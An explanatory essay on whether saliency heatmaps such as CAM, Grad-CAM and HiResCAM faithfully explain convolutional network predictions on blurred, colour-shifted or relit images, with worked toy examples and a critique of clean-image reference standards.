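# Faithfulness of explanations when convolutional networks predict on systematically biased images

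## Background: biased images, convolutional networks and heatmaps

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled pictures how to label new ones. People usually explain one of its predictions with a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours each location in the image by its importance to the prediction. The heatmap depends on the image as well as on the network, so a defect in the image can shift it. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) shows this with a photograph of a man and a fish. When the photograph is sharp, the heatmap for the label "Fish" lies on the fish. As the blur increases, the heatmap for the same label moves from the fish to the man. Under heavy blur, the network's top label also changes to "Dog".

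Before that point the label is still correct, but someone who checks it against a heatmap that highlights the man may reject it. The drift has two possible causes. With the fish blurred away, the network may have used the man's pixels, in which case the heatmap is accurate and the problem is in the network. Or the heatmap may mark pixels that contributed little to the label. Telling these apart requires knowing how the network computes a label and how the heatmap is derived from that computation.

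### Systematic error and its simulation

Blur of this kind is a systematic error. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of a measurement error that stays constant over repeated measurements or varies predictably. The rest of the error is random. A photograph is a measurement of light, so it can have both kinds of error. If someone photographs a white wall ten times with the white balance set for the wrong lamp, all ten pictures come out orange, and so does their average. The grain from the sensor differs in each picture, so averaging removes most of it.

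The JCGM defines "bias" as an estimate of a systematic error. Zhang and colleagues use the word for the error itself, so a biased image is a picture with a systematic error, and the clean image is the same picture without it. This meaning is unrelated to the racism or sexism in a model's outputs that "bias" usually refers to in discussions of machine learning.

A systematic error also differs from a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) mentions models that recognised horses by a copyright watermark and pneumonia by a metal token. The watermark misleads because it happened to accompany horses in the training pictures, whereas a systematic error such as blur need not accompany any label. The two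 can coincide, however. If most training pictures of foxes were taken at night, darkness would predict "fox", and a change of lighting would add or remove a spurious signal.

Images are blurred when the camera moves, the lens is out of focus, or someone blurs them to protect the privacy of the people in them. A wrong white-balance setting produces a colour cast. Outdoor light changes with the hour, season and weather. Wearable cameras that take pictures at regular intervals, without anyone aiming them, suffer from several of these problems at once.

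To study the effect of one such error, a researcher needs the same picture with and without it, and ordinary photography rarely supplies the pair. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from a clean image and add the error by formula. For blur, they replace every pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings:

$$x_\sigma(u,v)=\sum_{s,t}G_\sigma(s,t)\,x(u-s,\,v-t),\qquad G_\sigma(s,t)\propto e^{-(s^2+t^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

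Here $x(u,v)$ is the colour of the clean image at column $u$ and row $v$, the offsets $s$ and $t$ run over the neighbouring pixels, and the weights $G_\sigma$ follow a bell curve and add up to one. The width $\sigma$ (sigma) sets the strength of the blur, and $\sigma=0$ denotes the clean image. About 86% of the weight lies within two widths of the centre. At $\sigma=32$, the level at which "Fish" turned into "Dog", each pixel is therefore mostly an average over a disc about 128 pixels across, in a picture of at most 1000 by 1000 pixels. Gaussian blur spreads light equally in all directions, whereas a moving camera smears it along a path. Zhang and colleagues predict, rather than show, that motion and defocus blur have similar and slightly stronger effects.

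For a colour cast they vary the colour temperature, which is the temperature at which an ideal glowing body gives off light of a given colour. Low temperatures are orange and high ones blue; the neutral point in these experiments is 6600 kelvin, the light of an overcast sky. If $R_T$, $G_T$ and $B_T$ are the red, green and blue values of the glowing body at temperature $T$, on a scale from 0 to 255, then a pixel with the colour $(r,g,b)$ changes to

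$$\begin{pmatrix}r'\\g'\\b'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}255/R_T&0&0\\0&255/G_T&0\\0&0&255/B_T\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}r\\g\\b\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is diagonal, so each colour channel gets its own factor. The formula as printed conflicts with the paper's description of low temperatures as the orange direction. An orange lamp might have the values 255, 180 and 110, which give factors of 1, 1.4 and 2.3. These factors turn the picture blue, because dividing by the colour of a lamp is how a camera cancels it. Turning the picture orange would require the inverse factors, $R_T/255$ and so on. With either set of factors, the distortion is asymmetric, because the colour of a glowing body changes faster below 6600 kelvin than above it.

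For lighting, the researchers turned to a collection of outdoor scenes that fixed cameras had photographed at different hours and seasons. It contained very bright and very dark pictures and nothing in between, so they mixed the two, pixel by pixel:

$$I_{\text{biased}}(u,v)=(1-\rho)\,I_{\text{day}}(u,v)+\rho\,I_{\text{night}}(u,v)$$

The ratio $\rho$ (rho) runs from 0, the daytime photograph, to 1, the night photograph. The mix at $\rho=0.5$ is a double exposure. Shadows cast by the sun remain at half strength while the street lamps glow, and anything that moved between the two photographs appears as a ghost image. At $\rho=1$ the picture is simply the night photograph, so this series, at least, ends in a condition that occurs in real photography.

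### From pixels to class scores

Transformers, a newer design that relates all patches of an image to one another, have replaced convolutional networks in only some tasks. Buchner, Osuala and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*, report that convolutional networks remain the backbone of most software that outlines organs and tumours for radiotherapy. Le, Szczepanski and Poreba (2026), in *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers*, call convolutional detectors the dominant choice for real-time vision.

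The basic part of a convolutional network is the filter, a small grid of learned weights, often 3 by 3. The network slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, the filter's feature map. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right gives high values wherever a dark area borders a bright one on its right, so its feature map marks one kind of vertical edge. Blur softens edges, so it weakens the output of such a filter from the first layer on. After filtering, the network typically sets negative values to zero (ReLU), and the next layer runs its own filters over the resulting maps. From layer to layer, the grids become coarser and the patterns more complex, from edges to something like parts of objects.

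The heatmaps discussed here are computed from the last convolutional layer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) justify this choice as a compromise. The patterns at that depth are the most closely related to the classes, and the values still lie in a grid that corresponds to positions in the image. Later layers lose this grid. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of the last convolutional layer and $A^k_{ij}$ its value in row $i$ and column $j$. Such a layer may have 512 feature maps or more. Each map is a small grid, 14 by 14 in the widely used network VGG, and $Z$ is the number of cells in one grid, here 196.

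What follows the last convolutional layer turns the feature maps into one number per class, the class score or logit $s_c$. A final function, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The sum runs over all classes, so the probability of a class depends on the scores of the other classes, while its own score does not. Suppose a network with only two classes gives "Fish" a score of 4 and "Dog" a score of 2. The probability of "Fish" is then 88%. If the score for "Dog" rises to 5 and the score for "Fish" stays at 4, the probability of "Fish" falls to 27%.

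The ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet families use global average pooling, one of two common ways to get from feature maps to scores. They replace each feature map with its mean, and a single dense layer then computes each score as a weighted sum of all the means.

$$s_c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}+b_c$$

The weight $w^c_k$ is how much feature map $k$ counts toward the score for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. Pooling discards position, so a pattern in the corner of the grid adds the same amount to the score as it would in the middle.

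The other ending flattens the feature maps, which means that it strings all their cells into one long list and feeds the list to a dense layer. Now every cell has a weight of its own:

$$s_c=\sum_k\sum_{i,j}w^c_{k,ij}\,A^k_{ij}+b_c$$

Flattening 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells gives each class 100,352 weights, compared with 512 with pooling. The same pattern can then raise the class score in one place and lower it in another. Some networks, such as VGG, have several dense layers after the flattening, with a ReLU between them, so no single weight links a cell to a class.

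### CAM and Grad-CAM

The pooling ending makes a heatmap almost free. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that the two sums in the score can change places. Instead of averaging each feature map first and weighting the averages afterwards, one can weight the maps first, add them up cell by cell, and average at the end. The grid that exists just before that last averaging is the class activation map, or CAM:

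$$M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_k\,A^k_{ij},\qquad s_c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}M^c_{ij}+b_c$$

A toy case makes the bookkeeping visible. Let the last layer have two feature maps of four cells each,

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and let their weights for "Fish" be 2 and −1. The CAM then holds 8 in the upper left cell, −2 in the lower right and zero elsewhere, and its mean is 1.5. The network's own route leads to the same figure: the pooled values are 1 and 0.5, and 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Each cell of the CAM is therefore a literal share of the class score, apart from the constant $b_c$, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it made little difference to accuracy. (They also write the pooling as a sum and leave out $1/Z$; this changes the scale of the map and nothing else.)

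CAM needs the pooling ending. For a network with another ending, the user would have to replace the final layers and train again, and in most of the networks that Zhou and colleagues converted, classification got worse by one or two percentage points. Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, avoids this. In place of the final-layer weights it uses gradients. The gradient $\partial s_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score for class $c$ would change if the value in one cell of feature map $k$ rose slightly, and the same procedure that trains the network computes it for any ending. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all cells of a feature map to get one weight per map, and combines the maps with these weights:

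$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_k\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha^c_k$ replaces $w^c_k$ in CAM, and $L^c$ is the heatmap for class $c$. If the network ends in pooling, every cell of feature map $k$ has the same gradient, $w^c_k/Z$, so the average is also $w^c_k/Z$ and Grad-CAM gives the CAM up to a constant factor. If the network flattens the feature maps instead, the gradients differ from cell to cell, and Draelos and Carin proved that averaging them can make the heatmap mark places that the score does not use.

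Three further steps turn the small grid into the picture that people look at, and each discards or adds information. ReLU sets the negative cells to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it to keep only the evidence in favour of the class, and they found that without it the map sometimes covered other objects too. In the toy case, the −2 becomes 0, so the cells no longer average to the score. Rescaling then stretches the values to the range from 0 to 1. This makes heatmaps comparable in colour but hides their strength, so a map with a peak of 8 looks identical to one of the same shape with a peak of 0.08. This matters a good deal for blurred images, because a faint and a strong response to the fish can produce equally bright heatmaps.

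The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which creates smooth transitions between neighbouring cells. VGG takes images 224 pixels wide, so a 14 by 14 grid has one value for each square of 16 by 16 pixels, and the heatmap's soft outlines come from the interpolation. The size of the grid affects how well a heatmap locates objects. When Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, its grid grew from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 and its error in locating objects fell from 49% to 43%, although it classified slightly worse.

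The user chooses the class that each heatmap is for. For one photograph of a domed building, the CAM for "dome" covered the round upper part and the CAM for "palace" covered the flat lower part. The user can also request a heatmap for a class that the network ranks low, such as the "Fish" heatmap at a blur width of 32, where the network's first choice is "Dog".

In the pooling case, the weights $w^c_k$ are fixed once training ends. If the heatmap for "Fish" moves when the image becomes blurred, the feature maps must have changed, since nothing else in the formula can. The version of Grad-CAM that Zhang and colleagues print is less tidy. It takes the gradient of the probability $p_c$ instead of the score $s_c$, and by the rules of calculus

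$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=p_c\Big(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}-\sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

where the $j$ under the sum counts classes. The scores of all the other classes now enter the weights. If the code follows the printed formula, a rising probability for "Dog" alters the heatmap for "Fish" through the weights as well as through the feature maps.

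## What a faithful explanation of a biased image can mean

Zhang and colleagues call the "Fish" heatmap less faithful to the original scene when blur moves it from the fish to the man. Most researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches the network. The same heatmap can be faithful by one definition and unfaithful by the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for strictly separating faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often mixed. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They wrote about language processing, but the definitions apply equally to images. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation gives the program's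 actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because nothing in it would give the judge a reason to doubt it.

### Three standards

Let $x$ be the clean image, $x_b$ its biased version, $f$ the network in question and $H_f(x_b,c)$ its heatmap for class $c$. Three standards compare this heatmap with three different things:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{faithfulness to the model:}\quad & H_f(x_b,c)\ \text{ with }\ U_f(x_b,c)\\ \text{clean-map agreement:}\quad & H_f(x_b,c)\ \text{ with }\ H_{f_0}(x,c)\\ \text{plausibility:}\quad & H_f(x_b,c)\ \text{ with }\ P(x,c)\end{aligned}$$

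$U_f(x_b,c)$ maps what each location in this input contributed to the network's output for class $c$. An explanation that is faithful to the model shows which parts of the image this network used as evidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) requires an image explanation to identify all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. $U_f$ has to be worked out from the network's equations or from experiments on the network, because the image alone doesn't determine it.

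$H_{f_0}(x,c)$ is the heatmap that a reference network $f_0$, trained on clean images, gives for the clean image. Zhang and colleagues measure the agreement between the two maps as a correlation and call it "CAM Faithfulness". It measures how closely the heatmap matches the one expected if the picture were clean. Computing it requires the clean image and the reference network, but no knowledge of how either network works. Researchers who simulate the bias always have the clean image, but a picture that was blurred when it was taken usually has no clean version. The meaning of the score also depends on $f$. If $f$ is the reference network itself, only the image differs between the two maps, but if $f$ is a retrained network, the network differs too, and either difference can cause a low score.

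$P(x,c)$ is a map of where a person expects the evidence to be, so plausibility requires a person or an outline that a person has drawn. A heatmap is plausible if it would make sense to that person. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which discusses language models' explanations of their own answers, points out that expectations vary with expertise and that one case may have several valid explanations. For a picture of a tench, a freshwater fish, a specialist might look for the small barbels at the corners of the mouth, while most people would mark the whole body.

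### Four blurred pictures of a fish

Suppose the photograph has three regions, the fish, the man and the background, and we know how much each contributed to the score for "Fish". In every row of the table, the network labels the blurred picture "Fish". In the first row, it relies on the man and the heatmap marks him. In the second, the same network relies on the man, but the heatmap marks the fish. In the third, another network still relies on the fish, but the heatmap marks the man. In the last, the network relies on the background, as it did when the picture was clean.

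| Contributions to "Fish" in the blurred picture (fish, man, background) | Heatmap marks | Clean heatmap marks | Faithful to the model | Agrees with the clean map | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 0 | man | fish | yes | no | no |
| 1, 4, 0 | fish | fish | no | yes | yes |
| 4, 1, 0 | man | fish | no | no | no |
| 1, 0, 4 | background | background | yes | yes | no |

Two of the rows have the same picture, label and heatmap, which highlights the man. Clean-map agreement and plausibility are the same for both rows because neither depends on what the network used. If the network relied on the man, it should be retrained, but if it relied on the fish, the network is fine and the user needs a better heatmap method.

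The network that relied on the man while its heatmap marked the fish is in the same situation as the judge. It does well on two of the three standards, and the heatmap hides the fault. Poolpol and colleagues describe a medical equivalent, in which a heatmap lies neatly on a lesion but altering the lesion hardly changes the prediction.

For the network that relied on the background, the clean map is a flawed reference. Blur may remove the background's texture and leave the fish's outline as the best remaining clue. If the network then used the fish, and the heatmap reflected this, the heatmap would agree less with the clean map even though the prediction was based on better evidence.

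Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built convolutional networks in which each cell of the heatmap depends on a square of the image no larger than 33 by 33 pixels, and the class score is the average over the cells. The evidence for a class can therefore be traced to particular pixels. Brendel and Bethge searched a large set of photographs for the squares with the most evidence for each class. For the tench, a fish, many of these squares showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because photographs of tench typically show someone holding up the catch.

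Zhang and colleagues took their object pictures from ImageNette, whose fish class is also the tench, according to the documentation of the software library PyTorch. They used a different network, and in the example they print, the clean heatmap lies on the fish. But a network trained to recognize "Fish" from such photographs could easily learn to recognize fingers instead.

### Overlap with the object

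Draelos and Carin hold that a heatmap should show what the network used, even when that lies outside the object. If a network recognised a train by the tracks, the heatmap should mark the tracks. They argue that nobody can draw the correct heatmap by hand, because anyone who understood the network well enough to do so would not need one. They conclude that only a mathematical proof can establish whether a method is faithful to a type of network, and they give one for their own method, HiResCAM, on networks with a single dense layer after flattening.

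They therefore reject a popular way of scoring heatmaps, the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|S\cap O|}{|S\cup O|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of pixels where the heatmap exceeds some threshold, and $O$ is the set of pixels inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. The score is 1 if the two coincide and 0 if they have no pixel in common. Using this score to test explanations presupposes that the network used the object, which is in doubt. The score measures a kind of plausibility, where the outline represents a person's expectations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, classifies such localisation scores as measures of plausibility.

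In Draelos and Carin's results, choosing between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM by overlap would have meant choosing the wrong method on both networks. Grad-CAM had the higher mean IoU each time, with 31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on the other. But for these networks, HiResCAM reproduces the contributions to the class score exactly and Grad-CAM does not.

They do allow a low overlap score to count as evidence about the network once a proof has established that the explanation method is faithful. If blurring an image moves a heatmap from such a method off the fish, the network has started to use something else. Without the proof, the method could be at fault instead.

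Some practitioners work in the opposite order. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations in clinical software, first checks whether a method gives stable explanations for similar inputs, then whether they agree with expert annotations, and only then whether they reflect the model. It uses this order because an explanation that makes no sense to experts may offer little insight, even if it matches the model's workings. This is a sensible way to save experts' time when the network is sound. But if the network has begun to rely on the man, an accurate heatmap would fail the first two checks, and the evaluation would stop before testing whether it was accurate.

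### How much proof, and of what

Proof of faithfulness is hard to obtain. Draelos and Carin's proof does not extend to networks with several dense layers, such as VGG, and they knew of no gradient-based method with a comparable guarantee for every network. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that strictly faithful explanations would probably never exist, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must misrepresent it somewhere. They called for a graded standard, under which a method could be faithful enough for some tasks or some regions of the input space. Such a standard suits biased images, since a method could be faithful enough at a blur width of 4 and misleading at 32.

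A proof also settles only the claim it concerns. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model. A heatmap that highlights the man could mean that the prediction depends on him, or that he alone would be enough to produce it.

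These claims can favour different heatmaps. Suppose a network gives the blurred picture a 90% probability of "Fish", and suppose the probability changes as follows when someone hides parts of it:

| Visible part of the picture | Probability of "Fish" |
|---|---|
| everything | 90% |
| man and background | 85% |
| fish and background | 65% |
| fish only | 60% |
| man only | 30% |

Hiding the man causes a 25-point drop and hiding the fish a 5-point drop, so the prediction depends more on the man. But the fish alone preserves 60% and the man alone only 30%, so the fish comes closer to being sufficient. Both can be true because the man matters mostly in combination with the background. He suggests a fish when he is by a lake, but not when the background is removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established criteria, two of which correspond to these readings, can rank the same pair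 of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of criterion has to depend on the purpose of the explanation.

Their framework allows different criteria for faithfulness, but any test must use the model's score, either on the input in question or on altered versions of it. Clean-map agreement compares two heatmaps without using any score from the network it evaluates, so by this definition it does not measure faithfulness to the model, even loosely or indirectly.

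### The case for the clean image as reference

Zhang and colleagues would accept part of this. They grant that the deviated heatmaps of the ordinary network "truly reflect the model reasoning". In their view, then, the blurred fish picture belongs in the first row of the table, with a network that relied on the man and a heatmap that correctly marks him. This view has some support, because the standard form of their main network, Inception v3, has the pooling ending, so Grad-CAM on the class score gives the CAM.

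They want a network that is right for the right reasons, and they take the clean heatmap as the record of those reasons. They assume that the right reason for the label has not changed because the scene has not changed, that the user wants the right reason, and that the clean heatmap shows it.

#### Does an unchanged scene have an unchanged reason?

This premise is most plausible for blur and colour casts, which leave the fish where it was. But the "reason" for a label can mean either what makes it true, which is the fish, or what justifies someone in giving it, which is the visible evidence. Blur can change the evidence a great deal without changing the fish. At a width of 32, the fish may be a grey smear while the outline of a man holding something out in front of him is still recognisable. A person who guessed "fish" from the pose would be reasoning well, and a network that did the same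 would have a good reason for its label. Using the clean heatmap as the standard would count that reason as an error.

With lighting bias, the premise fails for some labels. The outdoor scenes had labels such as "Sunny" and "Dawn/Dusk", which describe the light itself. Mixing a night photograph into a sunny one changes which of these labels are true of the picture, so the daytime heatmap for "Sunny" cannot show the right reason for labelling the night version.

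Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This assumption might still justify the premise for weak distortions. Under it, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs is unfaithful. If a faint blur left the label at "Fish" but moved the heatmap to the man, the method would be at fault, and the clean heatmap would be the better guide to the network's reasoning.

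Jacovi and Goldberg report the principle as a working assumption and leave open whether it is valid. It is of little help when blur is strong, because the two inputs are then no longer similar in any useful sense. Zhang and colleagues also believe that the network reached the same label from different evidence, which the principle assumes cannot happen.

#### Does the user want the right reason?

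What counts as a faithful explanation depends on what the user is doing. As Jacovi and Goldberg observed in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), people use explanations to dispute a decision, to debug a model or to take its advice. Someone debugging a network or disputing its decision needs to know whether it looked in the wrong place or drew the wrong conclusion from the right place. They can't find this out from a heatmap that always marks the fish in a photo, wherever the network looked.

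A person who takes advice from the network, for instance to learn what a privacy-blurred picture shows, may be better served by a map of where the fish is than by a map of what the network used. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) supports the general point that users may benefit more from explanations that fit their context than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm, and the users it describes never asked how the algorithm worked. But what the network used still matters to this person. If it guessed "Fish" from the man in the picture, the label deserves less trust, and a heatmap that highlights the fish hides the reason for doubt.

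An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. In their paper on language systems, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights, because highlighted punctuation would make them suspect a wrong answer, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the program reached its answers.

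#### Does the clean heatmap show it?

Zhang and colleagues assume that the clean image's heatmap is truthful, and add that people should verify this. For their user studies, they chose ten photographs, one per class, and required each clean heatmap to be representative of the label, since debiasing towards an untruthful map would be "futile". They describe no such selection for the ImageNette simulation as a whole, which used 13,395 images, though the tench example is a reason to make one.

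Even when a network is highly accurate on clean images, its users still need to check how it makes its predictions. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical scientist whose model tracks a phenomenon perfectly and comes with a faithful explanation. The model may be organised like the phenomenon, or it may get the same results in a different way. The explanation correctly describes the model's organisation in either case, but the scientist cannot tell from accuracy and faithfulness which kind of model she has. Users of a network that recognised tench by the angler's fingers would be in the same position as long as every tench was pictured with an angler.

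If people have to approve the clean heatmaps first, those heatmaps serve as the reference because people find them plausible. Clean-map agreement then extends that approval to the biased images. Zhang and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, because selecting good images takes much less work than annotating each one. It does save work, but it makes clean-map agreement a measure of plausibility rather than evidence about the network.

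The clean reference is most defensible when the heatmap is presented as an estimate of what the reference network would mark if it saw the clean image. Zhang and colleagues describe their retrained network's explanations as made "as if the images were unbiased", which, taken literally, describes such an estimate. Agreement with the clean map is the right way to test it.

Viewers, however, will not usually read it that way. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation misaligned when it conveys information by a different mechanism from the one its users assume. Someone who sees a bright patch over a blurred fish will assume that the network found its evidence there. If the network did not, the heatmap is misleading, however well it matches the clean one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that someone could retrain an unfair model's explanations until the model appeared fair.

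### Which class to explain

When heavy blur changes the predicted label from "Fish" to "Dog", someone has to decide which class the heatmap should explain. Zhang and colleagues use the correct label when they train their network. In their user studies, they also showed the heatmap for that label, even when the network misclassified the blurred picture.

A fixed class is the right choice for measuring the effect of blur. The heatmaps for "Fish" on the clean image and "Dog" on the blurred one would differ even if the blur had left every feature map unchanged, because the two classes have different weights. But at the strongest blur, the "Fish" heatmap shows evidence for a class that the network did not predict, and rescaling hides how strong that evidence is. Choosing "Fish" also requires knowing that the picture shows a fish, which a user who has only the blurred picture may not know.

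To explain what the network did, the explanation has to be for the class "Dog". Shanklin and colleagues adopt a general form of this rule, in which the explanation is for the class that the model predicts for the input, and that class stays fixed while a test alters the input. With biased images, the class is "Dog" if the input is the blurred picture, but "Fish" if the input is the clean picture and the blur is one of the alterations. A researcher who reports heatmaps under heavy blur should state which picture was the input.

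According to Poolpol and colleagues, the choice between the predicted and the correct class also affects tests that alter the image and track the network's confidence. Their classifier of breast scans was right 57% of the time, so the two choices would track different outputs for the other 43% of scans.

It can help to print both heatmaps, as Brendel and Bethge did for misclassified pictures. In one of them, the network took a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, and the squares with the most evidence for the apple showed the edges of sliced cucumber. Even two heatmaps may not explain the mistake, however. Jacovi and Goldberg, drawing on research into how people explain things, note that "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?". For the blurred picture, the question is why the network preferred "Dog" to "Fish". In a network with a pooling ending, the difference between the two CAMs answers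 it:

$$M^{\text{Dog}}_{ij}-M^{\text{Fish}}_{ij}=\sum_k\left(w^{\text{Dog}}_k-w^{\text{Fish}}_k\right)A^k_{ij}$$

The mean of this map is the difference between the two class scores, apart from the constants $b_c$. Suppose "Dog" scores 5 and "Fish" scores 4, and two regions of equal size account for both scores. The man contributes 3 to "Dog" and 3.5 to "Fish", and the smear that used to be the fish contributes 2 to "Dog" and 0.5 to "Fish". Both heatmaps are brightest on the man. In the difference map, the man has −0.5 and the smear has +1.5, so the smear turned the label to "Dog" even though the man added more to "Fish" than to "Dog".

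## How Grad-CAM marks places the class score does not use

Blur or poor light can move a heatmap even when the network still relies on the same evidence. This can happen with Grad-CAM because it averages the gradients of each feature map, and the average may differ greatly from the weights the network applied to the individual cells.

### One weight for a whole feature map

In a network that flattens its feature maps and has a single dense layer after them, the gradient at each cell is simply that cell's weight in the class score:

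$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=w^c_{k,ij},\qquad \alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}w^c_{k,ij}$$

Grad-CAM multiplies every cell of feature map $k$ by the mean weight $\alpha^c_k$. The network multiplies each cell by its own weight $w^c_{k,ij}$. One feature map with four cells is enough to show the difference:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

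The score is 4 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, and all of it comes from the lower right cell. The mean weight is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives

$$L=0.5\,A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap is brightest at a cell in the upper left that added nothing to the score, and a quarter as bright at the cell that produced the whole score.

Suppose the feature map responds to bright spots and the image has a street lamp in the upper left. When the lamp comes on at night, it introduces a systematic error, raising the map's upper-left value from 4 to 8. The table shows this case and two others, with each heatmap rescaled so that its peak is 1.

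| Change to the picture | Upper left value | Lower right value | Score | Grad-CAM, upper left | Grad-CAM, lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| lamp comes on | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.125 |
| upper left darkens | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| lower right brightens | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |

When the lamp comes on, the class score stays at 2, but the heatmap shows the cell that produces it as half as important. When the upper left darkens, the heatmap's peak moves to the opposite corner, although the score and what produces it are again unchanged. In the last row, the relevant evidence triples, but the peak stays in the same wrong place. Whether a Grad-CAM heatmap shifts is therefore not reliable evidence about the network. In the same way, a network could still recognise a blurred fish from the fish itself while its heatmap marked the man.

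Averaging the weights can also make Grad-CAM leave out places that the class score uses. If the feature map has the values 2 and 1 in the same two corners, with weights of 3 and −5, the upper left adds 6 to the score and the lower right subtracts 5, which leaves 1. The mean weight is −0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a negative value, ReLU sets them to zero, and the heatmap is blank. Draelos and Carin describe the general constraint that each feature map's contribution to a Grad-CAM heatmap has the same relative magnitudes as the feature map itself, with either every sign kept or every sign reversed.

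Real networks have hundreds of feature maps. Before ReLU, the total error at a cell is

$$L^c_{ij}-\sum_k w^c_{k,ij}\,A^k_{ij}=\sum_k\left(\alpha^c_k-w^c_{k,ij}\right)A^k_{ij}$$

The error is zero if the weights within each feature map are all equal. Otherwise, the errors from different feature maps may cancel or add up.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, put a limit on how far the heatmap and the score can drift apart. Let $\Delta A$ be the change in the feature maps, for example from blur. Let $G$ hold the gradients of all cells and $\bar G$ the same gradients after averaging, with the mean of each feature map repeated in all its cells. Then, to a first approximation,

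$$\left|\,\Delta s_c-\Delta\sum_{i,j}L^c_{ij}\,\right|\le\lVert G-\bar G\rVert\;\lVert\Delta A\rVert$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares and $L^c$ is the heatmap before ReLU. With a single dense layer, the inequality is exact. In the street-lamp example, $\lVert G-\bar G\rVert$ is about 1.7 and $\lVert\Delta A\rVert$ is 4, so the gap can be at most 6.9. The actual gap is 2, since the score does not move and the summed heat rises from 2.5 to 4.5.

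The size of $\lVert G-\bar G\rVert$ depends on how uneven the gradients are. Averaging amounts to assuming that they have the same flat spatial pattern in every feature map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues looked for the single pattern that best fitted all the feature maps, and on real images it accounted for only 30–35% of the sum of the squared gradients. The flat pattern cannot fit better, so averaging discarded at least 65% of that sum.

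### HiResCAM and its proof

Draelos and Carin's remedy is to leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

The proof for networks with a single dense layer after flattening takes two steps. The gradient at each cell is the weight $w^c_{k,ij}$, so it can take the gradient's place in the formula. Adding up the resulting heatmap over all cells then gives back the class score, apart from the constant:

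$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_{k,ij}\,A^k_{ij},\qquad \sum_{i,j}H^c_{ij}+b_c=s_c$$

The network computes these products when it calculates the score, and HiResCAM only groups them by location. In the street-lamp example, it gives 2 in the lower right and 0 everywhere else, whether the lamp is on or off. The constant $b_c$ drops out because it does not depend on the feature maps. Draelos and Carin point out that Zhou and colleagues therefore did not need to set it to zero for CAM. The constant is the same for every image, so it could not explain anything about a particular one.

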